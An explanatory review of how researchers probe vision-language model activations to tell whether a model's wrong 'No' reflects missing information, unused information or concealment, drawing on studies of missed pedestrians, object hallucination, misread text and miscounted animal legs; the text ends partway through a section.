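# Probing a model's activations for content it says it does not perceive

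## What a denial leaves open, and how activations are read

Probing is a family of methods for finding out what information a neural network carries in its internal computations. As a network processes an input, each layer produces a vector of numbers, called an *activation*, for every position in that input. Researchers store these vectors and test whether a simple readout, often a linear classifier, can recover some property of the input from them. Much of this work concerns language models and *vision-language models* (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text. Sometimes the readout recovers something that the model's answer denies, such as an object in a photograph or a word the model was trained to conceal. Whether this shows that the model was dishonest depends on what happened to the information between the input and the answer.

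Suppose we show a VLM a picture of a street with a pedestrian in it and ask, "Is there a pedestrian ahead?", and it answers "No". Models small enough to run on a car's own hardware do make this kind of mistake. *Evaluating Small Vision-Language Models on Distance-Dependent Traffic Perception* (2025) gives examples of them missing objects within 20 metres, which any person would see at a glance.

The model could have arrived at that "No" in three ways. Its activations may contain no information about the pedestrian, because the figure was too small or an early layer discarded it. They may represent the pedestrian in a form that never influences the answer, which then comes from something else, such as the *language prior*, the reply that text statistics favour regardless of the image. Or the information could have shaped the answer, but the model withheld it.

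Content is *encoded* if some readout can recover it from the activations. It is *available* if it can influence what the model says or does, including its reports about that content. It is *withheld* if it is available but the model keeps it out of its report. Only withholding could be dishonest. A witness who says there was no pedestrian because he didn't see one gives false testimony, but he isn't lying. Likewise, a model isn't lying when it denies there is a pedestrian if that information wasn't available to its answer, even if a classifier can easily detect the pedestrian from its activations.

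Research on vision-language models mostly divides their errors into two kinds. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes perceptual failure, where a linear classifier cannot recover the needed information from the activations, from cognitive failure, where it can and the model still answers wrongly. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) draws nearly the same line between representation failures and utilisation failures. Neither scheme separates a model that withholds information about a pedestrian from one that fails to use it. That is reasonable for engineers deciding which component to repair, but it means that a high count of utilisation failures is no evidence of concealment. Many of these errors are also *mistaken reports*, as when a model calls a red traffic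 light green. A *denial* is a narrower category, covering only outputs that say the content is absent, unseen or unrecognised.

### From image to answer

Most open VLMs have the same layout. A *vision encoder* cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a feature vector. A *projector*, usually a small feed-forward network, converts these vectors into the input format of a language model. The language model then processes them in one sequence with the words of the question. InternVL3.5-2B, one of the models Theodoridis and colleagues examined, has an encoder of about 300 million parameters, a projector of 12.6 million and a language model of roughly 2 billion.

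Inside the language model, each position in the sequence has a running vector, the *residual stream*. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its result to it. Part of each layer, called attention, moves information between positions, which is how content from the image reaches the words that follow. After the last layer, an output layer uses the vector at the final position to compute a score, or logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. In the street scene, the relevant tokens are "Yes" and "No".

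The model may fail to report the pedestrian because the encoder did not represent them, the projector degraded the representation, or the language model carried it to the last layer without using it. Reading the activations at successive stages narrows down which of these happened.

The position a reading comes from also matters. In most current VLMs the image comes before the question, and each position can draw only on earlier ones. The activations at image positions therefore reflect the image alone, as Veikherman and colleagues point out, so a readout that finds a pedestrian there would find it whatever the user had asked. To affect the answer, the information must still reach the final position. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) studied this transfer in the open model LLaVA-NeXT by setting the residual stream at all image positions to zero, one layer at a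 time. This wrecked the model's descriptions when done in early layers, but after layer 12 it made almost no difference to their coherence, which is a looser standard than accuracy. A late-layer reading at image positions may therefore recover content from positions the model has largely stopped using.

Some models have more than one route from image to answer. The 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, which Theodoridis and colleagues tested, sends features from layers 6, 12, 18 and 24 of its vision encoder into the language model through separate projectors. Detail that has faded by the encoder's final layer can still reach the language model from an earlier one.

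### Linear probes

A *linear probe* is a classifier with one weight for each number in the activation:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation, w the vector of weights, b a constant, and p the estimated probability that the image contains a pedestrian.

To fit a probe, researchers need images with known labels. Theodoridis and colleagues made theirs in CARLA, a driving simulator, which let them render the same street with and without the pedestrian and change nothing else. They ran each VLM on the images and saved its activations at every layer. They then adjusted w and b until p matched the labels as closely as possible, without changing the VLM's weights, and tested the probe on images they had not used to fit it. For the pedestrian question, they trained on 400 images per class at each distance from eight simulated towns, chose the training settings using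 a ninth town, and tested on 50 images per class from a tenth.

In a toy example with two numbers per activation, w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. For an image with h = (1.2, 0.4), the sum is 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.5, and σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82, so the probe's estimated probability of a pedestrian is about 82%. For another image with h = (0.3, 0.9), the sum is −0.8 and p is about 0.31. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, but the calculation is the same.

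Researchers often report a probe's success as AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC equals the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Theodoridis and colleagues simplified each image to one vector by averaging over its patches, because an image fills many positions and storing every vector from every layer for thousands of images takes an impractical amount of space. Within the language model, they joined this average to the activation at the final position. Averaging does little harm when the question is whether a pedestrian is present, but it erases the layout of the scene. If a probe on averaged vectors cannot tell a pedestrian walking left from one walking right, the direction may still be recoverable from the arrangement of the patches. For spatial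 questions, Theodoridis and colleagues therefore also averaged the left and right regions separately.

There are two reasons besides simplicity to restrict probes to linear classifiers. A more flexible classifier might compute the property itself from partial evidence, in which case its success would reveal more about the classifier than about the VLM. The VLM's output layer is also linear, so information that is still encoded non-linearly when it reaches that layer cannot affect the answer. However, a successful linear probe does not prove that the model uses the information the probe found.

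### The logit lens

The *logit lens* uses the model's own output layer as the readout. Normally that layer sees only the final activation. The lens applies it to an earlier one:

probabilities = softmax(W·LN(h))

W is the output matrix, with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and LN is the model's final normalisation step, which rescales the activation to a standard range. The result ranks the tokens by how strongly the model would predict them if it stopped at that layer.

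Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, with the row (0.8, −0.2) for "Yes" and (0.1, 0.1) for "No", and a middle layer has h = (3, 1). Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives (1, −1). The logits are then 1.0 for "Yes" and 0 for "No", and softmax gives "Yes" a probability of 0.73. If the final layer has h = (1, 2), normalisation gives (−1, 1), the logits become −1.0 and 0, and "No" has a probability of 0.73. This sequence shows that an intermediate activation pointed towards "Yes" and that later layers reversed it. It doesn't show why, because better evidence, a language prior and trained concealment could all produce the same numbers.

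The main attraction of the lens is that it needs no labelled examples. However, it assumes that intermediate activations are already in the format the output layer expects. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, note that intermediate layers may organise information quite differently. If the lens finds nothing in an early layer, that is therefore only weak evidence that the content is absent. The lens is also limited to what single tokens can express.

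Veikherman and colleagues combine the lens with a probe. To test whether a VLM encodes that a car is yellow, they apply the output layer to each image position inside a box around the car. They then compute the share of competing colour words that rank below "yellow". If "yellow" ranks 40th in the vocabulary, "red" 300th and "blue" 12th, the score is 0.5 because "yellow" ranks above one of the two other colours. A logistic regression, which has the same form as the linear probe above, combines the scores from all layers to decide whether the VLM encodes the colour. A second readout checks whether the activations locate the car. The combined method reached an AUC of 0.95 on LLaVA-1.6-7B and 0.91 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. However, it uses a box drawn by human annotators and a fixed list of candidate colours, while the VLM has to locate the car and choose a word without them.

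### Encoder decoding

*Encoder decoding* fits a probe to the output of the vision encoder, before the language model comes into play. The formula is that of the linear probe, with the encoder's feature vectors, usually averaged over the patches, in place of h:

p = σ(w·v + b), where v = (v₁ + … + vₙ) / n

If a probe succeeds on the encoder's output, the encoder preserved information about the pedestrian. This doesn't show whether the projector passed that information on. The question can't have affected the result, because in this layout the encoder processes the image without it. Probing the encoder is most useful alongside probes of later stages. If a probe succeeds on the encoder's output but fails on the projector's, the projector probably lost the information. If probes succeed all the way to the final position and the model still answers "No", the problem is in how the language model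 turns its activations into words.

Encoder decoding is therefore the weakest of the three readouts as evidence of dishonesty. The encoder produces features rather than sentences, and the VLM can be said to have withheld information in those features only if it reached the part of the system that writes the answer.

None of the three readouts changes the model's behaviour. *Activation patching* copies activations from one run into another to test whether the output changes. For example, it can copy them from a run on a street with a pedestrian into a run on the same street without one.

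### How the methods developed

The linear probe in its current form dates to Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), though researchers were examining what networks learn decades before today's models. The paper compares probes to thermometers placed throughout a network, which measure it without affecting it. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer measured.

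That result is possible because later layers hold the information in a more usable form, even though processing cannot add information about an image that was not in the input. Alain and Bengio compare a picture of a lion with the same picture printed as raw computer code. The code contains at least as much information, but a person who needed to run from the lion could use only the picture. Likewise, the pedestrian's pixels are in the input from the start, and a probe tests whether the network has turned them into something that a very simple classifier can use.

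The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020, applying it to GPT-2, an early language model. Its readings tend to be vague in early layers and sharpen towards the final output. Two later versions address its weaknesses. The tuned lens learns a separate correction for each layer, so that intermediate activations better match the format of the output layer. The Jacobian lens, from 2026, estimates how a small change to an activation would on average alter the model's later outputs. This brings it closer to measuring whether an activation influences the output, but Barez and colleagues note that it too has limits, since it still reads out single tokens and works best in the middle layers.

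In *The First to Know*, presented at the European Conference on Computer Vision, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024) extended probing to the denials and false answers of VLMs. They fitted a linear classifier to the logits for the first token of a model's response, which form a vector of 32,000 numbers in the open model LLaVA. Although the first word is often uninformative, such as "The", its logits helped to identify three kinds of prompt across seven VLMs: questions that the image could not answer, requests for harmful content, and questions with a false premise, such as what three dogs are doing in a picture of two.

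The clearest comparison uses photographs taken by blind people, some of which lack the detail needed to answer the accompanying question. When Zhao and colleagues asked the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA directly whether each question was answerable, the logits of its reply separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUC of 0.75. A probe on the full set of first-token logits from the same prompt reached 0.90. Probes on later tokens did progressively worse. Zhao and colleagues call what the probe recovers "hidden knowledge" and suggest that the model loses it as its output comes to depend on the words it has already generated.

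Their control experiment supports a more modest description. LLaVA's vision encoder comes from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. A probe on CLIP's image and text vectors, with no language model involved, scored 0.86 on the same photographs. For the harmful requests, CLIP's text vectors alone reached 0.96, because the prompts contained phrases such as "without leaving a trace". Much of the signal came from the encoder or from quirks of the datasets, which a probe can exploit even when the model has nothing like knowledge that a question is unanswerable.

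The gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's is also smaller in the experiment closest to the missed pedestrian. On POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a given object is in an image, LLaVA answered 87.0% of questions correctly when the absent objects were chosen at random, and a probe trained on questions about 1,000 images reached 90.2%. On the hardest version of the test, the figures were 83.7% and 85.3%, and a probe trained on only 100 images did slightly worse than the model's answers.

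Zhao and colleagues also used the probe to change the model's responses. When the probe classified a question as faulty, they replaced the start of the response with a stock apology ending in "because" and had the model continue. Asked about the colour of some green teddy bears, MiniGPT-4 said the reason was that nobody had provided an image. The probe had correctly classified the question as faulty, but the model failed to explain what was wrong with it. This is a single example, but it shows that a model can fail to report a problem correctly even when a probe detects it.

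Later studies measured hidden knowledge more narrowly. Veikherman and colleagues estimated how often a model that answers wrongly about an object's colour, material or shape still encodes evidence for the right answer. Their estimates were 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Since a probe can succeed for the wrong reasons, they also tested it on images altered to make the evidence harder to see, and derived lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%. These bounds assume that the altered images fairly represent cases where the evidence is missing. They then increased the model's attention to the region around the object. This corrected errors twice as often where the probe had detected evidence as where it had not, which suggests that some of the encoded evidence was usable but had not influenced the answer. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) reports a similar improvement from highlighting the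 regions that a model's deep layers already attend to.

In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested three VLMs on twelve benchmarks. They could decode the evidence for the correct answer from intermediate layers, but it had little effect on the output until the final layers. When they exchanged activations between runs, only those from late layers shifted the answer. They call evidence "available" once it can be decoded, whether or not it influences the answer. A probe may therefore detect a pedestrian halfway through the network when that information has no effect there, which makes it harder to judge a model's honesty from a probe.

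Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, studied the reverse case, in which models claim to see what is not there. They gave nine VLMs an all-black image in place of the real one. Linear probes distinguished the black image from the real one with at least 99% accuracy at the best layer of every model, yet the share of cases in which a model invented an answer ranged from 1.1% to 99.4%. Hong and Quan conclude only that the activations register the missing image, and leave open whether that signal plays any part in the answer. Invented answers are also easy to miscount. Earlier versions of the study compared the likelihood of the model's reply with that of a fixed set of refusals, and so classed many replies that said the image was blank as fabrications. The corrected version is based on what the model wrote.

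## Missed objects: models that say no to something their activations encode

A false "No" about a visible object is the simplest kind of denial. Five recent studies compare such answers, or similar errors, with what probes recover from the activations. The researchers did not train any model to refuse or conceal, and they asked about things that safety training does not usually target, such as traffic barrels, colours and misspelt words. The results therefore show how often ordinary error can look like concealment.

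### A street with and without a pedestrian

Theodoridis and colleagues tested five VLMs with fewer than 4 billion parameters, one in two versions. They showed each model images of simulated streets, asked "Is there a pedestrian ahead?" and told it to reply in one word. They took the most probable next token as the answer. They did the same for traffic barrels. Other image sets varied the number of objects, their position or the direction they faced. In most sets, the object stood at one of six distances between 5 and 50 metres.

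The table gives the percentage of correct results at 5 metres. The encoder probe reads the last layer of the vision encoder. The final-position probe reads the activation from which the output layer computes the answer.

| Model | Pedestrian: answers | Encoder probe | Final-position probe | Barrel: answers | Encoder probe | Final-position probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5 | 99.0 | 94.9 | 99.5 | 91.0 | 99.1 | 100.0 |
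| InternVL3.5 | 87.0 | 98.1 | 94.8 | 82.0 | 93.8 | 99.6 |
| Qwen3-VL | 94.0 | 99.8 | 95.7 | 100.0 | 96.3 | 100.0 |
| VST-SFT | 92.0 | 99.5 | 99.7 | 85.0 | 96.8 | 100.0 |
| VST-RL | 91.0 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 86.0 | 96.8 | 100.0 |
| DriveFusionQA | 100.0 | 93.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.2 | 100.0 |

The final-position probe did at least as well as the model's answers in every case, and the difference was largest for barrels. InternVL3.5 answered 18 of the 100 barrel questions wrongly, while its probe made less than one error on average. The probe must therefore have been right about nearly all of those 18, although overall accuracy is usually a poor guide to the denied images, since a probe's errors may be concentrated there. The pedestrian result for the same model is weaker. InternVL3.5 made 13 errors and its probe about five, so the probe could have failed on more than a third of the images the model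 got wrong.

Half of the test images contained no object, so a model could err by missing a barrel or by reporting one that wasn't there. The published accuracies combine both kinds of error. They show that the models gave wrong answers about objects that a probe could classify correctly, but not how many of those errors were missed barrels.

The other image sets give extreme examples of both kinds of failure. Asked which way a pedestrian was walking, the models scored between 45% and 53%, about as well as guessing, and the final-position probes did little better, at 61% to 67%. Theodoridis and colleagues count this as perceptual failure. InternVL3.5 also scored 50% when asked which of a truck's indicators was flashing, but the probe reached 99.9%, which makes this a cognitive failure. In this case the model's error was to name the wrong indicator, not to deny seeing one.

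A probe trained on simulated streets might have learned some quirk of the simulator, so Theodoridis and colleagues tested the pedestrian probes on 168 real photographs from nuScenes, a collection of driving scenes. Accuracy ranged from 81.5% to 97.6% depending on the model, so the probes had learned something that carries over to real pedestrians.

They also tested whether the direction the probe had found affects what the model writes. While a model described an image of a pedestrian, they added a vector to its activations that pointed from "person" towards "no person":

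h′ = h + αs

Here s is the probe's weight vector, rescaled to length 1, and α sets the strength of the push. They tried five strengths on each image and counted the image as a success if any strength removed the pedestrian from the description and left the rest accurate. For every model, at least 94% of the images were successes.

The result shows that the direction can influence a description, but the success rate covers only images in which the model originally mentioned the pedestrian. The result doesn't show that the same information had any influence when the model answered "No".

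One result suggests that encoded content can lose its influence on a model's output. In DriveFusionQA, a model fine-tuned for driving, probes could read the number of pedestrians well, but pushing the activations from "one" towards "two" changed only 3 of 38 descriptions. Theodoridis and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have weakened the connection between the count and the output. They did not search thoroughly for the best way to apply the push, so their method could also explain the result.

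### How "No" can win

The final-position probe and the output layer read the same vector, and both are linear. They can still disagree because they weight it differently. If only "Yes" and "No" are in play, the model answers "Yes" when

(u_Yes − u_No)·h > 0

where u_Yes and u_No are the output layer's rows for the two words. The probe answers "Yes" when w·h + b > 0, and researchers choose w and b to fit several hundred labelled images of this very question.

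Suppose a street with a pedestrian gives h = (1, 3) and the same street without one gives h = (−1, 3). A probe with w = (1, 0) and b = 0 correctly scores them 1 and −1. If u_Yes − u_No = (1, −1), the output layer scores them −2 and −4, and because both scores are negative, the model answers "No" to both. The pedestrian raises the score by 2, but this isn't enough to overcome the −3 that the second coordinate contributes in both cases. The encoded information can therefore affect the output even when the answer is wrong, and a successful probe doesn't show that the model first arrived at "Yes" and then suppressed it.

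Competition between words with the same meaning can have a similar effect. The vocabularies of these models contain about 150,000 tokens, including several spellings of "yes". If "Yes" has a probability of 0.30, "yes" 0.15, "YES" 0.10 and "No" 0.35, the three spellings of "yes" add up to 0.55, but "No" is still the most probable single token.

Theodoridis and colleagues looked for this by training a classifier on the logits that could use only a few tokens. For the pedestrian question in VST-RL, those tokens included several variants of "none" and "yes". In many of the image sets, a few such tokens closed most of the gap between the model's answers and the probe. But the classifier also selected a Chinese phrase meaning "deputy director", and it had only 24 training images per class, so some of its success may come from chance patterns. The researchers treat competition between similar tokens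 as one likely cause among several.

The wording of the question mattered too. VST-SFT's accuracy on barrels fell from 85% to 56% when the prompt left out the instruction to use one word and the list of possible answers, and the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" were compared directly. If the model had recognised the barrels and was deliberately concealing them, there would be no evident reason for its accuracy to depend so much on the format.

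Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, make a stronger claim about where such errors arise. They took 500 photographs from a dataset widely used to train VLMs and covered one object in each with a black patch. They then asked eleven models whether the object was present in each original and each altered photograph.

Most of the errors were "Yes" answers about covered objects. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "Yes" for 51.0% of the covered objects and missed only 4.6% of the visible ones. Qwen2-VL-2B was the only model that erred more often on visible objects, missing 11.6% of them and answering "Yes" for 5.8% of the covered ones.

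Li and colleagues trained linear probes on ordinary images and tested them on the altered ones. The probes mostly scored above 95%. Accuracy at image positions fell from 100% to 94.92% as the information passed through the language model, while the model's own answers were correct 80.79% of the time. From this gap of 14 percentage points, they conclude that the bias lies mainly in the output layer. They also found that this layer gave higher scores to absent objects that often appear alongside visible ones, such as a television in a picture with a remote control, which suggests competition from the language prior.

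However, the 94.92% comes from image positions, so the same gap would appear if attention had failed to carry the information to the final position. The final-position probes of Theodoridis and colleagues are better evidence for a fault near the output, because they use the vector that the output layer receives. But they show only that the vector and the output layer are poorly matched. Earlier layers may have written the information in a form that the output layer could not decode correctly.

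Li and colleagues also retrained only the output layer, about 2% of the model's parameters, to make phrases about invented objects less likely. This considerably reduced the number of invented objects. The bias may still have begun elsewhere in the model, since adjusting the output layer could compensate for it.

### Printed text

A model can also deny that an image contains a word plainly printed in it. Kawasaki, Tanaka and Nishida (2026), in *Responses Fall Short of Understanding*, tested this with questions such as "Is the text in the image 'Spencerlan'?", where the printed word was "Spencerian". They used Qwen2.5-VL 32B, Gemma3 27B and LLaVA-NeXT 13B, all much larger than the driving models. Three other tasks covered simple colours and shapes, the parts of a page, and comparisons within charts.

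For each layer of the language model, they trained separate probes on the image positions, the question's positions, all positions together and the final position. For every model and task, the best probe was more accurate than the model's own answers. The final position usually gave the best result, and the information was often easier to read in the middle layers than in the last one.

Probes on image positions mostly performed close to chance. Kawasaki and colleagues suggest this may be because the image comes before the question, or because averaging obscures a detail as small as one letter. The printed word may therefore be encoded at those positions even though a linear probe cannot predict from them whether the answer is "yes".

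Kawasaki and colleagues deliberately used hard examples, keeping only items that a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL 3B, had answered wrongly. This removed 78% of the candidates, so the gap they measured may not represent ordinary documents. The probes also had an advantage, since for most tasks they were trained on 100,000 labelled examples, while the VLM had to answer without such training. The VLM also had to convert its answer into a digit, 1 for yes and 0 for no, and information could be lost in that extra step.

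In the word task, a probe could also learn to reject odd spellings in the question without using the image. The false candidates were the smaller model's misreadings, and many of these, like "Spencerlan", may not be real words. Testing a probe on the questions alone would show how much of its accuracy comes from the spellings.

In a second experiment, Kawasaki and colleagues fine-tuned selected middle layers. This improved the models' answers and narrowed the gap more than fine-tuning every layer did. Probe accuracy also rose, so the training seems to have made the relevant information clearer as well as helping the models use it, which suggests that the two kinds of failure can overlap.

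### Estimating the share of each kind

A probe can misclassify an individual error, but it may still be possible to put limits on how common each kind is. Veikherman and colleagues did this for questions about the colour, material and shape of objects. Let μ be the share of a model's errors for which the evidence was encoded. Let n be the share for which the probe finds no evidence. Then

n = aμ + b(1 − μ)

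where a is how often the probe finds nothing when the evidence is encoded, and b how often it finds nothing when the evidence is missing. Since aμ cannot be negative, n is at least b(1 − μ), and therefore

μ ≥ 1 − n/b

Nobody can measure b directly, because nobody knows which errors lack the evidence. Veikherman and colleagues estimated it by adding noise to the object until it was harder to make out but still recognisable. They assumed that the probe would find nothing at least as often in images that lacked the evidence as in these noisy ones.

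For LLaVA, the probe found no evidence in 15.6% of the errors. The published lower bound of 77.5% implies that it found none in about 69% of the noisy versions, since 1 − 0.156/0.69 ≈ 0.77. The upper bounds are less useful because blurring the background to make the object stand out barely increased detections.

The lower bounds depend heavily on the assumption about b. Noise destroys an object's texture and edges, which might otherwise help a probe guess its material or colour. Many of those cues could remain in an ordinary photograph in which the model failed to encode the evidence. If the probe found nothing in only 40% of such photographs, the lower bound for LLaVA would drop from 77.5% to 61%.

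Their experiment with increased attention to the object gives some independent support. Multiplying the attention weight on the object's region by about seven, before rescaling, corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had found evidence and 12% of those where it had not. It also made 4.7% of the previously correct answers wrong.

None of these errors was a denial, because the model had to choose from a list of answers in the prompt, such as eleven colours, and the list had no option for being unable to see the object. The bounds suggest that VLMs often fail to use what they encode, but the proportions may differ for false "No" answers.

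### When the encoding is weak

Some missed objects are barely encoded in the activations. In the driving images, the probes for an object's presence were close to perfect at 5 to 20 metres by the encoder's middle or later layers, but less accurate at 30 to 50 metres. At 30 metres, a pedestrian occupied 49 by 92 pixels of a 1920 by 1080 image, and a barrel only 34 by 43, less than a thousandth of the picture. The probes did worse on barrels than on pedestrians, which Theodoridis and colleagues attribute to the barrels' size and perhaps to their rarity in training data.

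The loss began in the encoder, and the language model recovered part of it. To compare tasks with different numbers of possible answers, Theodoridis and colleagues rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1:

corrected accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

On this scale, accuracy for pedestrians at 50 metres rose by 32% between the first and last layers of Ovis2.5's language model, which can use the question to focus on the relevant part of the image. The probe may also cause part of the apparent loss, because averaging over the whole encoder output dilutes the few patches that contain a distant pedestrian. Still, accuracy was lower at long range than at short range throughout the network, so a model that misses a pedestrian 50 metres away may have had much less information about it than about a nearby one.

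Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, looked for images where the answer hardly depends on the relevant part of the picture. An automatic detector finds the object named in the question, and the test blurs that region. If the detector finds nothing, it blurs the whole image. The test then compares the model's probabilities for the next token before and after:

VSI = Σ p(t) ln[p(t) / q(t)]

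The Visual Sensitivity Index (VSI) compares a model's token probabilities when it sees the clean image with those when it sees a blurred one. If blurring lowers the probability of "Yes" from 0.90 to 0.88, and "No" has the remaining probability in each case, the index is about 0.002. If blurring lowers "Yes" from 0.90 to 0.5, the index is about 0.37. Zhang calls an image insensitive for a model if the index is below 0.05. Across six VLMs and three benchmarks, between 40% and 97% of images met this criterion.

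Zhang then took 83 images that were insensitive for Qwen3-VL and trained a probe on each model's vision encoder to distinguish clean images from blurred ones. The probes were right 72% to 79% of the time, while the models' most probable answer changed for only 2% to 11% of the images. Zhang concludes that the encoder registers the blur but the language model does not use it, and calls this a routing failure rather than a lack of information.

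The control images make that conclusion less secure. On these images, where the models did respond to the blur, the probes scored 86% to 91%, which Zhang takes as confirmation that the method works. On the images where the models ignored the blur, the probes' error rate was 21% to 28%, roughly twice as high as on the controls. This means that the encoders represented the change less clearly on those images. On the corrected scale, accuracy was 0.72 to 0.81 on the controls and 0.44 to 0.58 on the images where the models ignored the blur. Weak encoding is therefore still a plausible explanation for some of the insensitive answers.

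Zhang measures the disconnect by subtracting the share of changed answers from the probe's accuracy, which gives 0.66 to 0.71. This measure exaggerates the disconnect because a probe that guessed at random would be right half the time. If the answers never changed, the result would be 0.5 even with nothing encoded.

The same images tended to be insensitive across models. The models' rankings of the images had an average correlation of 0.40, and of 0.55 on POPE. Zhang attributes this to similarities in how the encoders learned to match images with text. The rankings would also correlate if some objects were hard for any encoder to represent, or if some questions had an obvious answer that the language model could give without using the image.

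Insensitivity to blurring is different from denial, and it often does no harm. On POPE, Qwen3-VL was wrong on 10.5% of images in the lowest fifth by index and on none in the highest fifth. The pattern reversed on MMVP, a benchmark of visual details that CLIP tends to miss, where the error rate was 15% in the lowest fifth and 25% in the highest. An answer may also stay the same after blurring for a good reason, since a large blurred bus can still look like a bus. Zhang's probe detects the blurring rather than the bus.

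In Zhang's examples, three models were wrong about the same six images with more than 99% confidence, and blurring the relevant region made almost no difference. In some of these, the models denied an object that was clearly visible. Zhang describes the evidence in all six as detectable by the encoder, based on the probe's results for the 83 images. But that probe tested for blur and was wrong about a quarter of the time, so it cannot establish that the encoder had registered the denied object in any particular image.

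## Five-legged animals: a vision encoder that registers what the answer gets wrong

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, probed for the exact detail that their models got wrong, which Zhang did not do. They edited pictures of animals to add a leg and asked VLMs to count the legs. The models nearly always gave the normal number for the animal, such as "four" for a five-legged dog, which is a mistaken report rather than a denial.

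### Counting legs

Vo and colleagues used an image generator to draw well-known animals from the side, then had it add one leg to each. They discarded any picture in which the extra leg was unclear. This left 91 animals, of which 23 were birds with three legs and 68 were mammals with five. They asked neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

Five commercial models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and o3, counted perfectly on a sample of unedited pictures. On pictures of animals edited to have an extra leg, their accuracy averaged 2.12%, and 94.14% of their answers were the animal's usual number of legs. GPT-5 and Grok-4 did little better, at 4.76% and 2.56%. These are all 2025 models, so newer ones may score differently. Human participants who saw an edited picture for two seconds counted correctly 93.75% of the time, and even those who saw it for a fifth of a second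 were right half the time.

The animals belong to a larger benchmark that also includes altered logos, flags, chessboards and optical illusions. Results across the benchmark suggest that a language prior drives the errors. Average accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14% when Vo and colleagues removed the background, which often helps to identify the subject. Accuracy fell by 4.49 percentage points when they printed the subject's name above the image. Telling the models to ignore prior knowledge and use only what was visible raised accuracy by less than 2 points.

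The models also usually failed when they could compare the pictures directly. Vo and colleagues showed them an original animal beside its edited version and asked whether the two had the same number of legs. The models correctly answered "No" only 11.76% of the time. Answering "Yes" is the closest the models came to a denial in these experiments, since it implies that there is no difference.

### Probing each stage

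Vo and colleagues used a small open model, LLaVA-OneVision, to find out where information about the extra leg was lost. It combines SigLIP, a 400-million-parameter vision encoder, with a 500-million-parameter language model. They generated 6,594 pictures of mammals with four or five legs, trained logistic regressions on 5,598 of them and tested the regressions on 696.

The encoder probe used the average of SigLIP's patch vectors, a list of 1,152 numbers. Two other probes used averaged activations, each a list of 896 numbers, from after the projector and from the language model's last layer. Vo and colleagues repeated the test on pictures cropped to the lower half of the animal and on drawings of four or five rectangles. The table gives the percentage of correct results.

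| Readout | Animals, full picture | Animals, cropped to legs | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on encoder output | 95.26 | 95.98 | 99.42 |
| Probe after projector | 91.24 | 93.39 | 98.41 |
| Probe on last language-model layer | 89.08 | 95.40 | 100.00 |
| Model's own answers | 49.71 | 41.95 | 65.52 |

The model scored 49.71% on full pictures, about what guessing would give. It answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals, so almost all of its correct answers came from normal animals. The encoder's output distinguished the two groups well, and most of that information was still present in the last layer. However, the last-layer probe averaged over positions, so it doesn't show that the information reached the final position.

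Vo and colleagues conclude that the language model overrides the visual evidence with memorised knowledge. The results on rectangles suggest that this is only part of the explanation. A drawing of rectangles has no familiar count, yet the model gave wrong answers for about a third of these drawings while the probes were almost perfect. The model seems to have trouble turning what the encoder registers into a number, even when it has no strong prior about the answer. The results on cropped pictures also suggest this, since cropping reduced the share of five-legged animals that the model called four-legged to 78.30%, but the model's overall accuracy also fell.

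The probes may also have succeeded without detecting a count. The five-legged pictures had gone through an extra round of editing, which could have left detectable traces. Cropping removes any traces in the upper half of the picture but not those around the legs. Running the four-legged pictures through the same editor without adding a leg would test whether the probes rely on such traces. A fifth leg or rectangle also adds edges and covers more of the picture, and a probe could use these differences even if nothing in the activations represents "five".

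El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, report a similar problem with probes that predict whether a VLM will miscount. The probes did well on activations from the vision encoder, but El-Shangiti and colleagues think this is more likely due to a spurious correlation than to the encoder registering the coming mistake. VLMs make more errors on images with many objects, and such images are also denser, so a probe can predict errors by recognising crowded scenes. Their warning concerns probes for errors, not for the count itself, but Vo and colleagues' probe could have used visual density in the same way.

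The gap between encoder and answer also appears in tasks other than counting. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) compared VLMs with direct readouts of their vision encoders on six tasks that depend on vision, such as judging depth and matching points between images. The VLMs did much worse than the readouts, in some cases close to chance. Fu and colleagues considered three possible bottlenecks: loss of visual information inside the model, badly worded prompts, and the language model's failure to use the information it received. They found that the third was the main one, and that the language model's existing biases toward certain answers also carried over to the VLM.

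### The true count inside the language model

At each layer of the language model, Zhou and colleagues used a small neural network, rather than a linear classifier, to probe the final position of the prompt for a count from one to nine. They trained these probes on ordinary photographs for which the VLM had given the correct count, then applied them to the edited images from Vo and colleagues' benchmark.

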